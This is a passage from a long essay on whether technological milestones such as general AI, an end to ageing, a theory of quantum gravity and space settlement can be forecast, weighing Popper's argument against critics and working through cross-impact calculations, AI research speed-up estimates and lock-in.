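Popper called the second step decisive. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had worked out how the internet would operate, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

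### Why a predictor cannot predict itself

Popper admitted that this was not yet a logical proof. He published a more formal argument in *The Open Universe* (1982), crediting the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose a computer must predict today what it will have calculated by Friday. If the calculation has no shortcut, the computer must go through every step and won't have the answer until Friday, too late for a prediction. A second computer can't help if the first one uses its output, because the two then form one larger predictor with the same problem. Popper applied this argument to whole societies, since scientists who read each other's work also form one large predictor.

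Self-prediction can also fail when the predictor acts against its own prediction. A programmer can write a program that predicts at noon whether it will print 0 or 1 at one o'clock and then prints the other number, so its prediction is always wrong. People can similarly make a published forecast false by reacting to it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, argues that Marx spoiled his own prediction this way, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's faults and act to prevent a revolution.

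But a predictor can still know a good deal about its future results. Imagine a computer that lists the prime numbers in order. Long before it reaches the millionth prime, it can estimate the number with the formula

*n* (ln *n* + ln ln *n* − 1)

For *n* = 1,000,000, this gives an estimate of about 15.44 million before the computer has found the prime. The millionth prime is 15,485,863, so the estimate is only 0.3% too low.

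The formula works because mathematicians have proved a theorem about how primes thin out. Nobody has proved a similar theorem about scientific discoveries, so forecasters have to rely on past rates and trends, which can change. Their forecasts are therefore uncertain, but not impossible. In *The Open Universe*, published in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith states Popper's result as the claim that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". Shane Legg gives his forecast of minimal AGI as a probability, so he does not claim certainty.

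### What Popper conceded

Popper limited the argument as soon as he had stated it. He wrote that it rules out predictions of social developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

The argument therefore does not rule out conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For example, the estimate that a treatment halving the risk of death would add about seven years of life holds whether or not researchers ever find such a treatment.

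The concession also makes the third step too strong. Knowledge influences some parts of history much more than others. Everyone who will be 25 or older at the end of 2050 is already alive, so a forecast of how many 60-year-olds a country will have then depends mainly on death rates and migration. A medical discovery could change the total but could not add people who were never born. No similar limit applies to how discoveries could change the world's main source of energy by 2150.

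### Knowing that, knowing when and knowing what

Someone can forecast that physicists will find a theory of quantum gravity without knowing the theory. Popper's second step does not distinguish between predicting that a discovery will happen, when it will happen, what people will discover, and what they will do with it.

The Human Genome Project shows that scientists can forecast a large addition to knowledge, and roughly its date, without knowing what they will find. In 1990 its scientists planned to read the human genome, the complete sequence of human DNA, by 2005, and they finished in 2003. But when biologists ran a betting pool on the number of human genes, every guess was higher than the estimate of under 25,000 that settled it in 2003.

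The project's date was fairly predictable because the scientists already had a method that worked and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Dates are harder to predict when a problem needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Hawking could also say what kind of theory he wanted, but he kept changing his predicted date for it. The four milestones therefore differ in how predictable they are, depending on whether they need such an idea.

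| Milestone | What a forecaster may know in advance | What depends on knowledge nobody has yet |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | Roughly when systems will pass stated tests, if current trends last | What the systems will discover |
| Quantum gravity | That physicists will produce more candidate theories | Which theory is right and whether it has any practical use |
| Space settlement | When Mars is in reach and how much cargo a city needs | Whether children can grow up healthy there |
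| An end to ageing | When a trial will report | Whether the treatment works, and for whom |

People can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery. The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, gives an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* in his interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*. In the novel, written around 1870, a character argues that there must be a continent at the South Pole because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the southern seas have far more icebergs than the northern ones. Explorers had not yet established whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea, but the character's conclusion was right.

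Verne had a correct conjecture before anyone could confirm it. Physicists may be in the same position with quantum gravity. If one of today's candidate theories is right, they already have the content of a future discovery without knowing it. Popper regarded all scientific knowledge as conjecture, so he can't easily deny that such a theory is knowledge before an experiment supports it.

### What a discovery makes possible

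Knowing that a discovery is coming may not help much in predicting its effects. Deutsch imagines someone forecasting energy production in 1900, when radioactivity had just been discovered and nobody knew it could supply power. If this person had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by mid-century and that global warming would never happen. They would have missed the movement that turned many people against nuclear power. Deutsch mostly blames that movement for nuclear power's limited use, although high building costs also mattered. Nuclear plants now generate only about 9% of the world's electricity.

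Deutsch's date of 1900 matters, though, because H. G. Wells predicted atomic energy only fourteen years later. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, based partly on the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radium, a scientist unlocks atomic energy in 1933 and engines are running on it by 1953. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first nuclear plant to supply an electricity grid opened in 1954. Wells was lucky with the dates, and he was wrong about the bombs, which went on exploding for weeks. But he had some basis for his prediction, because physicists had by then measured how much energy radium releases.

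A development becomes much easier to foresee once people know of the phenomenon behind it. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, and Deutsch points out that many microorganisms have no fixed lifespan. These facts make general AI and an end to ageing reasonable subjects for a forecast, as nuclear power was in 1914 but not in 1900. But they aren't enough to predict how society would change afterwards. Wells also imagined a world government in his novel, and none has formed.

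### Inventions that nobody has named

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point about content in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age person who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the person has to describe one, and in doing so invents it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that MacIntyre called this "radical conceptual innovation" and listed it as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs.

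The wheel argument does not apply to the four milestones, because people have already conceived of them. People likewise predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. The argument does apply to developments missing from the list. A forecaster could be right about all four milestones and still leave out the development that matters most in 2096, and nobody could point out the omission today.

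MacIntyre's other three sources of unpredictability would remain even if science and invention stopped, which makes his case broader than Popper's. People cannot predict their own decisions before making them. They also try to outguess one another, as players do in a game, so each has a reason to be hard to predict. And trivial accidents can have large effects. MacIntyre still accepted that people can predict a good deal, and thought they need to in order to plan their lives.

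MacIntyre had put forward an even stronger view in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). He argued that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences must fail, because such explanation needs a kind of predictability that social events lack. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this, noting that it would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the argument but attributed the difficulty to the way people's interpretations of themselves help to make many events what they are. On Taylor's account, a forecaster might get the technology of 2096 right and still misdescribe it, because people may by then have different ideas of what counts as work, illness or old age.

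### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch accepts predictions that follow from good explanations, meaning explanations whose details are hard to change without spoiling them. He rejects prophecies, which claim to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, for example, provided people never acquire both the means and the wish to move the planet.

Deutsch, as quoted in noah's notes, writes that when new knowledge will significantly affect a phenomenon, no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome". That would rule out any probability estimate for the arrival of AGI. Deutsch also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He does allow probabilities for impacts by asteroids from the asteroid belt, because astronomers can calculate those probabilities.

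Deutsch applies the rule to himself. Walker asked about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that seemed to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch could not remember the wording, but said that any claim that humans will solve the problem "within X years" is prophecy. He defended only the weaker claim that nothing in known biology requires a fixed limit to human life. By this standard, both Ray Kurzweil's date of 2032 and a confident forecast that nobody will end ageing before 2200 are prophecies. Sivers records the same point in his notes on the book, where he says that blind optimism and blind pessimism both involve claims to know the unknowable.

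The argument goes too far when it rules out probabilities. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 open problems it tried. If the company ran the same model on another 4,000 problems of the same kind, anyone could sensibly forecast around 240 solutions without knowing any of the proofs. Each solution would be new knowledge, and the forecast would be easy to score.

Deutsch could fairly reply that this forecast relies on an explanation, namely that the model and the type of problem are the same. This reveals a weakness in forecasts of milestones such as the arrival of general AI, which will happen only once and so has no obvious base rate. The percentages given for such milestones may be poor, but we would have to score them to find out, because logic alone cannot show it.

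### True by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a more basic objection to the second step. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. By this definition, nobody has future knowledge now, but it doesn't follow that such knowledge will exist. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. The reason is true, but the exam may not contain any questions the students can't answer.

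The objection refutes Popper's claim to have "strictly logical reasons", but it weakens his conclusion less. He wrote that *if* knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate some of it. Hardly anyone doubts that it will grow, and even Mises Wire expects unknown discoveries to influence history. The case for unpredictability then rests on experience, which can show that some subjects are more predictable than others.

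Popper's argument also rests on a weak historicism of its own. To conclude that the coming centuries are unpredictable, he has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events, which is itself a general forecast about history based on a past pattern. He could avoid this forecast by making his conclusion conditional as well: if knowledge keeps growing, people cannot foresee everything that depends on it. That claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer refutes all long-range forecasting.

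McDonough, a philosopher, finds another gap in the argument. Its first step is about human knowledge in general, but its second is only about scientific knowledge. The argument works against Marx, who presented his theory as a science, but McDonough thinks it fails against Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive sense of the destiny of cultures. McDonough also gives an example in which new knowledge leaves behaviour unchanged. Mary learns from a psychiatrist that she ruins her relationships out of fear of intimacy, yet a year later she disappears a few days before her wedding.

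Mary's case is a reasonable warning against assuming that every discovery changes what people do. It works much less well as a defence of Spengler, because McDonough shows only that Popper has not ruled out intuitive foresight, not that anyone has it. An intuition about a culture's destiny also gives no date or measurement to judge it by.

In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argues that Popper's critique goes too far and asks in what sense researchers can study the long-run future in a falsifiable way. This approach is more useful to forecasters. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 can plainly be missed, so it meets Popper's best-known test for science, falsifiability.

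### Laws, trends and longtermism

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani uses Popper to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. He distinguishes laws from trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet, but trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall after the first year and two feet tall after the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

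Masrani finds the same mistake in longtermist estimates of how many people might ever live. One set of estimates multiplies the number of centuries by the lives in each century. The total is 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth for 10^4 centuries with 10^10 lives in each, and 10^45 if digital minds fill the Milky Way for 10^11 centuries with 10^34 lives in each. The multiplication works as a conditional forecast, but assigning a probability to each scenario is difficult because the largest total is 10^31 times the smallest and will dominate any average unless its probability is almost zero.

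Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued in reply to an earlier essay by Masrani that forecasting climate change and forecasting dangerous AI "differ in degree, not in kind". The climate of 2100 will be affected by social, economic and technological development, which all depend on future knowledge. If Popper's argument made planning for AI pointless, it should also make climate policy pointless, which few people accept. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest only on trends such as Moore's law.

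A simple climate calculation shows that each of them is partly right. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

Δ*T* ≈ *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C* is the concentration of the gas, *C*₀ is its level before industry, about 280 parts per million, and *S* is the warming from a doubling, probably between 2.5 and 4°C. If the concentration reaches 560, the warming is therefore 2.5 to 4°C. Physics supports that conditional forecast. But no law gives the concentration in 2100, which depends on policy and on inventions such as cheaper batteries. Masrani half concedes this in an appendix, where he follows the statistician Nate Silver in doubting climate forecasts 80 or 100 years ahead.

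AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physical part. Researchers have observed a trend linking computing power to what AI can do, but it may break. Masrani is right that this is an important difference. But he also calls the forecast "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. A broken trend could make the forecast wrong, but not nonsensical, because its meaning is clear enough for evidence to count for or against it. When Masrani was writing, the leading example of progress was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff give them.

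### How many years ahead?

Popper wrote about what people will know "tomorrow", and his argument specifies no number of years. If it ruled out forecasts for 2096, it would also rule out forecasts for next year on any subject that new knowledge affects. Someone who says that detailed forecasts become worthless after "a few decades" needs an extra premise about how fast knowledge grows and how quickly it disrupts the subject being forecast.

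McDonough suggests that economists might forecast the effect of a stimulus over a few years, but not over 10 and certainly not over 50 or 100. He gives no measurements. Simple models produced usable 25-year ranges for average economic growth, though average growth is easier to forecast than the effect of one policy.

A rough calculation shows what the missing premise has to contain. Suppose that each year there is a constant chance *h* that some unforeseen discovery overturns a forecast. The forecast then has an even chance of surviving for *T* years, where

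(1 − *h*)^*T* = 0.5

If *h* is 5%, *T* is about 14 years. At 2% it is 34 years, at 1% it is 69, and at 0.1% it is almost 700. "A few decades" therefore implies a yearly risk of around 2%. That may be reasonable for energy or medicine, but it is much too high for the orbit of a comet and may be too low for software. The risk can also change over time, and would rise if AI sped up research.

Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion by comparing societies. In a static society, where knowledge hardly grows, people can expect their great-great-grandchildren to suffer from the same diseases as they do, if the society survives. Most such societies were eventually destroyed by nature or by other people, and the forecasts then failed. In a dynamic society, he says, survival itself makes the future unpredictable, because people keep learning.

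Meteorologists face a similar limit, which they can measure because small errors in today's weather data grow at a known rate. For detailed forecasts, the limit is about two weeks. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for the effects of new knowledge on history. Anyone who names a limit of a few decades has to estimate how fast knowledge will grow in that time, and Popper argued in his second step that nobody can do this. They can extrapolate from the past instead, but then they are relying on a trend, as the forecasters they criticise do.

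## Working out how the order of milestones changes the forecast

A limit of "a few decades" depends on how often something unforeseen overturns a forecast. People already foresee general AI, a theory of quantum gravity, space settlement and an end to ageing, so a forecaster can be more specific about these. Critics of detailed forecasts argue that nobody knows the order in which these milestones will arrive, and that each one changes the others. A forecaster can use simple numbers to estimate how much difference this makes.

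### Counting the possible histories

If all four milestones arrive, they can do so in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. But some may never arrive. There is 1 possible history with no milestones, 4 with one, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four, for a total of 65. With ten milestones, the total is 9,864,101.

These counts prove little by themselves. A hundred coin tosses can produce about 10^30 different sequences, but a forecaster can predict the rough number of heads without knowing the sequence, because it will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

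The histories are also far from equally likely. General AI comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, and if it is only a few years away, those 6 might share 90% of the probability. Many histories also differ only in ways that don't matter to a particular person. A pension fund manager planning up to 2060 needs to know whether people will stop ageing by then, but not whether physicists confirm a theory of quantum gravity before or after settlers build a city on Mars, so the 65 histories fall into two groups for that manager.

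The number of possible orders understates the difficulty in one way, because an order contains no dates. Ageing might end one year or ninety years after general AI arrives, and the order would be the same. The comparison with coin tosses also fails if early milestones change the odds of later ones, as they are supposed to.

### How far one milestone can move another

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that from 2026 medicine has a 1% chance each year of ending ageing. The median date, when the total chance reaches 50%, comes from solving

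0.99^*T* = 0.5

which gives 69 years, or about 2095. Now suppose that general AI arrives in 2030 and raises the yearly chance to 10%. There is a 96% chance that ageing is still unsolved in 2030, so the remaining wait comes from solving

0.96 × 0.9^*t* = 0.5

which gives 6.2 years. The median date is now about 2036, so one uncertain event has moved another by nearly sixty years. If general AI arrives in 2060 instead, the median for ageing is 2063. Each year of delay in AI delays the end of ageing by about eleven months.

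If a forecaster is unsure about AI, averaging the possibilities can give a date that fits none of them well. For example, if there is an even chance that general AI arrives in 2030 or not at all this century, the median date for ending ageing is about 2046. But the chance of ending ageing by then is 82% if AI arrives and only 18% if it doesn't.

Those two conditional forecasts are more useful than the average. If the assumptions are right, their average Brier score would be about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know when AI will arrive can therefore still make an informative forecast about ageing, as long as they state what it depends on.

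### Cross-impact analysis step by step

Cross-impact analysis extends this reasoning to many events that affect one another. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a promotional game that he and Olaf Helmer developed for Kaiser Aluminum in 1966. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events.

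Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Later versions work like this:

1. Experts choose a set of events and estimate each one's probability of happening by a certain year.
2. For every pair, they estimate the new probability of one event if the other happens.
3. The program converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and treats each influence as a number that multiplies the odds. This keeps every probability between 0 and 100%.
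4. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens, and the program adjusts the odds of the others.
5. It repeats this until it has decided every event, which completes one imaginary history.
6. It generates a large number of histories and counts how often each event occurs.

The experts must agree on what their starting probabilities mean. They can judge each event on the assumption that none of the others has happened, or they can take the others into account from the start. In the second case, the answers in step 2 have to fall within certain limits. If event *n* has probability P(*n*) and event *m* has probability P(*m*), then the probability of *n* if *m* happens must lie between

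(P(*n*) + P(*m*) − 1) / P(*m*) and P(*n*) / P(*m*)

or between 0 and 100% where the formula gives a value outside that range.

Estimating how one milestone would change the chance of another can expose a contradiction in a forecast. Suppose someone gives general AI a 90% chance by 2100 and ending ageing a 20% chance overall. They can't also believe that AI would raise the chance of ending ageing to 60%, because the upper limit is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. If the 60% is right and AI still has a 90% chance, the overall chance of ending ageing must be at least 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

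### A small table for the four milestones

This example for 2100 also uses invented numbers. The starting probabilities, which assume that none of the other milestones has happened, are 90% for general AI, 20% for an end to ageing, 10% for a confirmed theory of quantum gravity and 5% for a self-sufficient settlement in space. The table shows how much each milestone multiplies the odds of the others.

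| If this happens | Odds of ending ageing | Odds of confirming quantum gravity | Odds of a self-sufficient settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | × 6 | × 3 | × 4 |
| An end to ageing | – | × ½ | × ½ |
| A confirmed theory of quantum gravity | × ½ | – | × ½ |
| A self-sufficient settlement | × 1 | × 1 | – |

The table has no column for general AI, on the assumption that no other milestone affects it. General AI helps with all the others by designing drugs, searching for theories and controlling the robots that build a settlement.

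If ageing ended first, leaders of laboratories and governments might keep their posts for centuries and defend the ideas they grew up with, which would slow new physics. People who expected to live a thousand years might also refuse dangerous journeys to Mars.

New physics could lead to new weapons, and a war could interrupt progress in medicine and spaceflight. The first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. But a theory of quantum gravity whose effects appear only at enormous energies may not lead to any weapon, so a forecast that includes this influence could greatly overstate it.

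In one imaginary history, the program picks general AI and draws 0.37, which is below 0.90, so AI arrives. The odds of ending ageing rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. The next draw is 0.52, so ageing ends too. A confirmed theory of quantum gravity now has odds of 1/9 × 3 × ½, or a 14% chance, and a settlement has odds of 1/19 × 4 × ½, or about 10%. The last two draws are 0.80 and 0.44, so neither happens.

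With only four milestones, a forecaster can average over all 24 orders exactly instead of simulating them. These are the results.

| Milestone by 2100 | Starting probability | Average of all orders | Program decides AI first | Program decides AI last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| An end to ageing | 20% | 37% | 54% | 20% |
| A confirmed theory of quantum gravity | 10% | 15% | 21% | 10% |
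| A self-sufficient settlement | 5% | 9% | 13% | 5% |

The order matters most for the ageing milestone, which is nearly three times as likely when AI comes first. A self-sufficient settlement also becomes more likely, but in every column it is still fairly safe to forecast that there won't be one. So some forecasts change little with the order, even when milestones interact strongly.

The table also shows which guesses deserve more work. The average chance of ending ageing is 37% if AI multiplies the odds by 6, 19% if AI does nothing for medicine, and 48% if it multiplies the odds by 20. The effect of long life on people's willingness to explore matters much less. People who expect to live for centuries might be more willing to spend years travelling, but the average chance of a settlement rises only from 9% to 12% if long life doubles the odds instead of halving them.

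### What the table cannot supply

The influences are guesses, and running the table thousands of times on a computer doesn't improve them. The method assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones, which Gordon calls "unproved". For the four milestones, nobody has seen a society both before and after general AI.

The number of judgments about pairs also grows quickly, from 90 for ten events to 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Judging pairs isn't enough, because three events together may have an effect that no two have. For example, general AI and new physics might together produce a weapon that neither would produce alone.

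A less obvious problem is that the program chooses the order at random. In Gordon's chemical industry example, increased government intervention raises the chance of declining returns on research from 20% to 40%. Yet when he makes the intervention certain and runs the program, the chance comes out at only 29%. This is mainly because, in about half of the histories, the program determines whether returns decline before it reaches the intervention, so the intervention has no effect. For the four milestones, the program puts AI last as often as first, although the evidence suggests it will probably come first. The third column of results is therefore a better guide than the average.

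### Where Vinge puts the limit

The table is based on the assumption that general AI changes the odds of other milestones but leaves the forecaster's list and reasoning intact. Vinge disagreed. He argued that animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can imagine the result of an action before trying it and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines more intelligent than humans to be an equally large step, and to bring within a century developments that people had thought might take a million years.

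Vinge's horizon therefore depends on when such machines arrive, not on a fixed number of years. If they arrive in 2035, a forecast for 2040 is beyond it, but if they arrive in 2090, even a forecast for 2080 is within it.

Vinge also distinguished weak superhuman intelligence, a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from the strong kind. The strong kind would think in ways that people can't, just as a dog could not reach human insights by thinking for a thousand years. If only the weak kind is developed, forecasters might get the dates wrong but still be right about what happens. They could also be wrong about which problems anyone will be trying to solve if the strong kind is developed.

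But even with strong superhuman intelligence, some claims about the future would be better than others. If current physics is right, no spacecraft will reach the nearest star within four years of launch, however clever its designer. Vinge himself expected that, after superhuman AI arrived, machines of roughly human ability would remain useful for some tasks and competition would drive the development of better machines. He had good reason to distrust detailed stories about that period, but we can still forecast its constraints.

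### A century of progress in ten years

More recent writers have tried to estimate the speed-up. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that once AI matches the total research effort of humans, a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

In their model, this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. A rough calculation shows why. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, the total over the next century will be about 1,240 times this year's amount. If effort instead doubles every year, the total after ten years is close to that, at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times this year's amount. This calculation ignores any loss from researchers duplicating each other's work.

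Forethought expects far more growth than that. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with humans. Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected growth is still a thousand times larger.

This margin is less reassuring than it looks, because the allowance is based on the assumption that large amounts of extra thinking can replace experiments. If an experiment takes ten years, a thousand times more thinking won't shorten it.

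Estimates for AI research alone are even more dramatic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research if *r* is above 1, but slows down if *r* is below 1, because each improvement makes the next one so much harder. Historical data from three areas of AI give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But the limited data also suggest that this can't happen if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, and nobody knows whether it does.

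A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked forecasters about a smaller acceleration, in which AI makes six years' progress in two. They gave it an 18% chance if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Cross-impact analysis needs conditional forecasts like this one. OpenAI is still a long way from meeting the condition, as its agents fail most tasks of four to eight hours without human help.

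### Why an uneven speed-up changes the order

Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. If so, a forecaster can't just keep the same list of events and move the dates closer together. People would also think no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, but if events had moved ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had about 31 hours and might well have chosen differently.

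An uneven speed-up can reverse the order of two milestones. Suppose an end to ageing needs 60 years of thinking and 10 years of trials, while a permanent base on Mars needs 20 years of thinking and 30 years of construction and flights. Without AI, the base is ready in 2076 and ageing ends in 2096. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast and nothing else changes, ageing ends after 16 years, in 2042, and the base is ready after 32 years, in 2058. These numbers are invented too, but anyone who forecasts the order of milestones after general AI needs to know how much of each project is thinking.

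The same distinction limits the total speed-up. If a share *s* of the time can't be shortened and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

times as fast. Even if *k* is infinite, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than a tenth of the time is fixed. Drugs approved in the 2010s took an average of ten and a half years to get from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, two generations of drugs, with the second building on the results of the first, would not fit into a compressed decade.

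Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two models from this year. In one, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the slowest tasks hold back growth even when AI does most of the work, because other tasks can't easily replace them. In the other, Davidson and colleagues model innovation as a network and find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking is the last bottleneck, and that even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent an economic singularity. In the formula above, a fixed share of 1% does rule out unlimited growth, but it still allows a speed-up of nearly 100 times, well above the ten times needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

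According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts about how AI might affect research. That limit is defensible, but it leaves the disagreement about later decades unresolved.

### What thinking cannot replace

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that if machines did all the computer work better and more cheaply than people, science would still be limited by the need to choose which questions to pursue, get access to the physical world, establish what the evidence supports, and decide who is responsible for acting on it. He accepts that clever machines would help choose questions and check evidence. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, and a public authority still has to approve certain decisions.

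Mathematics has few of these limits. Mathematicians maintain a table of 126 records for the old problem of finding the largest networks in which every point is within a few steps of every other. DeBardeleben counts 192 improvements to the table between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the records. The data show how fast a field can move when a computer can both propose an answer and check it, though they don't prove that AI was responsible.

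More thinking can also stop producing new starting points. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which an AI system generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped getting further from where it had begun, although it still found new connections between them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related thought experiment in which a modern AI is trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. It would have to obtain measurements of radioactivity and DNA before it could get far in nuclear physics or genetics.

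One reasonable reply comes from Forethought, which expects AI to design much better experiments, run many of them in parallel, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly suggests that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove the bottlenecks in checking results. Automated laboratories already help where samples and procedures are standard, though they help less with a unique telescope observation or a ten-year trial.

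Forethought also points out that the average pace of progress could be a century per decade even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress at all. But ending ageing depends on medicine, and confirming a theory of quantum gravity depends on physics. Mathematics and software could therefore make a century of progress by 2040 while two of the four milestones remain unmet.

The earlier calculation about ageing can also include these limits. If general AI arrives in 2030 but trials prevent it from raising the yearly chance until 2040, the median date becomes about 2045 instead of 2036. AI then brings the date forward by fifty years rather than nearly sixty, which is still a very large change.

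### Whether different orders end in the same place

The order may matter less in the very long run. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if people never effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Whether ageing ends before or after people settle Mars would then affect only the period before they reach that point.

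Dates also stop mattering on a long enough timescale. *The Most Important Century*, a collection of Karnofsky's essays from Cold Takes, argues that even a delay of 100,000 years would hardly matter, because spreading through the galaxy at the speed of existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years.

This argument works only if research continues through any setback and all routes lead to the same technologies. Some historical evidence supports the second condition. Peoples in Mexico developed farming, cities and writing without contact with Europe or Asia. But Europeans were the first to have ocean-going ships, guns and steel, and had lived with smallpox for centuries. Those differences, together with local allies, helped Hernán Cortés destroy the Aztec empire within three years of landing in 1519. The two societies had made many of the same inventions, but it mattered enormously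 which of them got certain technologies first.

Bostrom accepts this limitation, saying that the results of having every technology may depend on the order in which people develop them, as well as on laws, choices and chance. The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, not what they will do. McGowan's few broad possibilities for the year 3000 include both thriving cities on Mars and a ruined Earth where elites live in protected enclaves. A forecaster who can't choose between these has avoided the confusing details but still doesn't know the outcome.

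### If AI makes institutions permanent

General AI might also make the long run more predictable through lock-in, in which institutions or values become so stable that they last for a very long time. In 2022 the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that general AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursued them, for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

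Part of their case is that computers can correct errors in stored information. Suppose a government keeps several copies of its founding rules, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. Every year a computer compares the copies and restores the version held by the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%, or 26% over a thousand years. With eleven copies, the chance is only about 0.04% over a million years. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so it doesn't account for a war that destroys all the copies or a ruler who changes them on purpose.

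To keep a society fixed, people would have to keep obeying its rules as well as preserve them. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers why past rulers could not keep their societies fixed. They died, new generations had different values, and no government could watch everyone or prevent every natural disaster. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes of change. Ending ageing alone would remove one of them, since a dictator who never died would not need a successor.

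Karnofsky also notes that an open society can become locked in at any time and may then never open again. If the risk of lock-in were 0.1% a year, a society would have less than a 1% chance of staying open for 5,000 years. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the calculation fails if locked-in societies sometimes collapse.

Competition is harder to remove. The economist Robin Hanson has objected to the idea of lock-in because a government with complete control at home could still lose a war. Karnofsky replies that competition might end if one group gained an overwhelming lead from AI, if rivals agreed to divide up space, or if settlements proved easier to defend than to attack. Otherwise, it might continue in a fairly predictable way, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings filling the galaxy. Or societies might deliberately preserve freedom and variety, which would keep the distant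 future unpredictable. Karnofsky admits that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

But even if lock-in happens, it makes the future predictable only for people who know what has been locked in. Before then, it makes the future harder to predict, because a small accident whose effects would otherwise fade could decide how people live for millions of years. For example, if a company develops general AI a few months before a rival, its values might become permanent instead of the rival's. To use lock-in to forecast the year 10,000, someone in 2026 would have to know who will be first and what they will want.

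## Adding climate disruption and other setbacks

The calculations about the order of milestones assume that research continues at its normal pace or faster. The delay from a serious setback depends on whether it permanently lowers the world's income, slows income growth, or causes a collapse that interrupts research.

### Turning a setback into a delay

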